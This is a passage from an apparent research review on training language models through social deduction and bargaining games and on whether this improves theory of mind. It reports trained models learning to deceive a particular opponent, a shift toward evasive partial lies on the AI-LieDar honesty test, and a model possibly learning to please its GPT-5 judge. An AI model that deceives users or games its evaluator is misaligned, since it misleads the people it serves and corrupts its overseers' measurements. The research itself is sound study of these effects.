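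A simple calculation shows why the signal is weak. Suppose a well-judged accusation raises the probability that another player votes for a werewolf from 40% to 70%, and that this raises the villagers' chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A learner needs about 800 games with the accusation and 800 without it to detect the effect on winning with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), but only about 20 of each to detect the effect on the vote.

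Real conversations make this harder. All the learner's messages in a game share one reward, so a win reinforces any blunders too. A model also rarely writes the same message twice, whereas an agent in a gridworld has only a handful of actions and can try each one many times.

Zhang and colleagues did find one role in which winning was a good enough training signal. In Avalon, the evil side can still win after its missions fail if its Assassin correctly identifies Merlin, a good player who secretly knows who is evil. An agent that always played the Assassin improved steadily, while agents that always played one of three other roles had much noisier results. The Assassin's messages also became shorter. Little of what it said before its guess affected the result, so its reward depended mostly on identifying Merlin.

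He, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with win-or-lose rewards in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3 models on three hidden-role games and tested them on three others. Each model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It then played one seat alongside frozen copies of the imitation-trained model, against a team played by a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's win rates against Gemma.

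| Version | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with strategy advice from GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After imitation and win-or-lose reward | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Imitation hardly helped with the new games, so most of the improvement there came from playing to win. This may have worked partly because He and colleagues played each deal eight times from the same starting roles and compared the results, so the learner got no credit for a lucky deal. The imitation stage probably helped too, by teaching the model to write coherent messages before it was trained to favor the ones that earned more reward. But nobody has tried this method and Zhang and colleagues' method with the same model and game, so it is uncertain why their results differ.

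The main run used 288 games for each of 180 updates, or 51,840 games in total. The hide-and-seek agents, which started from scratch, needed 132.3 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps, about 2,500 times as many. With that many episodes, agents can learn even from a weak, noisy signal. A language model can learn from far fewer, presumably because it has already learned the language and roughly how people accuse and defend one another.

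But the gains on new games were fragile. He and colleagues chose the 180-update version because it did best on those games. A second run with the same method reached 51.4% after 60 updates but fell to 38.1% by 180, and ten lighter runs averaged 45.8%. When the main run continued to 240 updates, its win rate rose on the training games but fell to 44.7% on the new ones.

The model also learned different things on each side. As part of the majority, which has to find the hidden players, it voted for them more often, even in new games. Its win rate on this side against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not trained against, rose from 40.8% after imitation to 57.2%. On the hidden side, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. It therefore seems to have learned to deceive Gemma specifically, which it could do without a general model of what its opponents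 believe.

Even the majority's coordination may be simpler than it looks. After 120 updates, about half of the model's speeches were near copies of earlier ones. Repeating a teammate's accusation helps a group vote together, but it doesn't require working out what the teammate believes.

### When one model plays everyone

In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a single model plays all the participants in a conversation. In the Werewolf version, winners received a reward of 1, or 0.75 if they had left the game early, and losers received 0. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played them.

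In self-play, one side always wins, so poor play earns a reward whenever the other side plays worse. Jiang and colleagues report that training fails easily without safeguards, with models starting to repeat the game's instructions or mix languages. They therefore started from games by human experts, used GPT-5 to withhold reward from poor messages, and stopped training when quality collapsed. Their claim that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision seems too strong given this much help.

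Their evidence about specific skills is also hard to interpret. Werewolves that survived to the end concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those the group eliminated. But this compares successful and unsuccessful players, not the model before and after training, and good concealment would help a werewolf survive even if training had taught it nothing.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on Sotopia, a collection of role-played conversations between two people who often have conflicting goals, using GPT-5's score for each conversation as the reward. They then had this model and one trained with an earlier method, Sotopia-RL, each converse with the original model. Their model scored higher on qualities such as persuasion, empathy and seeking compromise, even though GPT-5 had not scored these separately during training. However, GPT-5-Chat judged this comparison,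 so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5 models score highly.

### Rewards for reading and influencing others

Zhang and colleagues found that more specific rewards worked better. To reward reading other players, they had the model predict which side each player was on, and a program compared its answer with the true roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%.

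In Werewolf, the model's list of suspects was scored by F1, which penalises both missed werewolves and false accusations. After one day of discussion, the untrained model scored about 0.42 and the trained model about 0.53. After three days, the untrained model scored 0.34 and the trained model 0.75. The trained model improved as evidence accumulated, while the untrained model got worse, so training had apparently taught the model to use what players said and did.

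To reward influence, the researchers had the other players vote on a proposed Avalon team before and after reading the learner's message. The reward could then reflect how many votes the message had changed. After training, the group's decision went the way the learner wanted 11 to 21 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

Influence can backfire if a player misreads the others. A villager who persuades the group to suspect the wrong player helps the werewolves. In a test without training, Zhang and colleagues asked models playing villagers to plan how to influence the group. This lowered the villagers' win rate with Qwen3-4B from 21% to 12%. When the model also had to write down who it thought the werewolves were, the villagers won 34% of games.

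Zhang and colleagues then trained all the players on one side with both rewards. In nine-player Werewolf, the villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%, although winning earned no reward. In separate tests against nine models, they won between 72% and 96% of games. Zhang and colleagues also report better ratings from human evaluators. But one of their checks concerns overlap between a "scalable evaluator" and an opponent model, so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings.

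These results do not show how much better the specific rewards are than rewards for winning, because the win-or-lose experiments trained only one player. The combined reward also included points for events such as voting out a werewolf, which is how the villagers win. Because the program scored beliefs against the true roles, the designers were teaching the models to read others, much as Aitchison and colleagues did with their bonus for deception.

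*EpiAgent* avoids the need for such labels by rewarding a guess about another player according to how well it predicts what that player does next. In *EpiAgent* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model plays a bargaining game and a simplified form of poker. Each player has a secret style. In bargaining, for example, it may be patient, balanced or urgent. Before acting, the model writes down its guess *ẑ* about the other player's style. The guess then earns

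*r* = log *p*(*o* | *h*, *a*, *z*, *ẑ*),

where *o* is what the model observes next, *h* is the history, *a* is the model's own action and *z* is its private information. Suppose a seller suddenly cuts its price. If the model considers this 30% likely from an urgent seller and 5% likely from a patient one, the guess "urgent" earns log 0.30 = −1.2 and the guess "patient" earns log 0.05 = −3.0. (The actual reward also adjusts for the length of the observation.)

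The model calculates these probabilities itself and also plays the opponent during training. Like Self Other-Modeling, which interprets a partner through the agent's own policy, the method probably works best when the other player resembles the learner. Training alternates every ten updates between rewarding good guesses and rewarding success in the game.

Comparisons with untrained models are not very informative here. One of them made an illegal move in 23% of poker episodes and lost 3 points each time. The table instead compares three trained versions by the average reward each earned as the seller in bargaining and as the first player in poker, against the same five opponents.

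| Version | Bargaining | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| No separate guess | 0.248 | 0.040 |
| Writes a guess, but trains only its actions | 0.204 | 0.031 |
| Writes a guess and trains both | 0.321 | 0.091 |

Writing down a guess about the opponent's style helped only after the model trained on its guesses too. The researchers also replaced the guesses during play with random ones or with the opponent's true style. As the buyer in bargaining, the model earned 0.160 with its own guesses, 0.009 with random ones and 0.197 with the true style. The order was the same for the seller and for both poker roles, though the seller gained little from its own guesses (0.429, versus 0.406 with random ones).

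This is causal evidence that the model uses what it writes about the other player. But a style is a type of partner, not a belief that can become outdated. The werewolf hunters similarly learned to infer other players' roles, but nobody tested whether they knew when another player was mistaken.

### The missing test before and after training

None of the four game studies reports an independent theory-of-mind test before and after training. The study by He and colleagues did test for effects outside the games, using AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has an incentive to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% of conversations after imitation to 31% after 240 updates, while partial lies, such as evasions, rose from 27% to 45%. A preference for partial lies seems to have carried over from the games, but that isn't evidence of a better understanding of what others believe.

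The same researchers cite a 2026 follow-up in which Sarangi and Salam again found that practice on theory-of-mind questions didn't carry over when the task's structure changed. Practice with games might carry over better because different opponents make different mistakes, but the evidence so far comes from other games.

None of the six studies appears to have examined internal representations of belief before and after training, either. Zhang and colleagues and *EpiAgent* evaluate beliefs that the models write down, which may differ from what the networks represent internally. He and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether this kind of reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often.

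The probes and interventions that revealed the lookback mechanism could help settle this for theory of mind. If training on games mainly leads a model to use beliefs it already represents, probes should detect those beliefs about equally well before and after training, but altering their representations should change the model's votes more afterward. If training improves how well the model tracks beliefs, the probes should become more accurate, especially when another player is wrong about something and the model has the correct information. Comparing the model with a copy trained equally long on games without hidden information would show how much of either change comes from practice at games in general.
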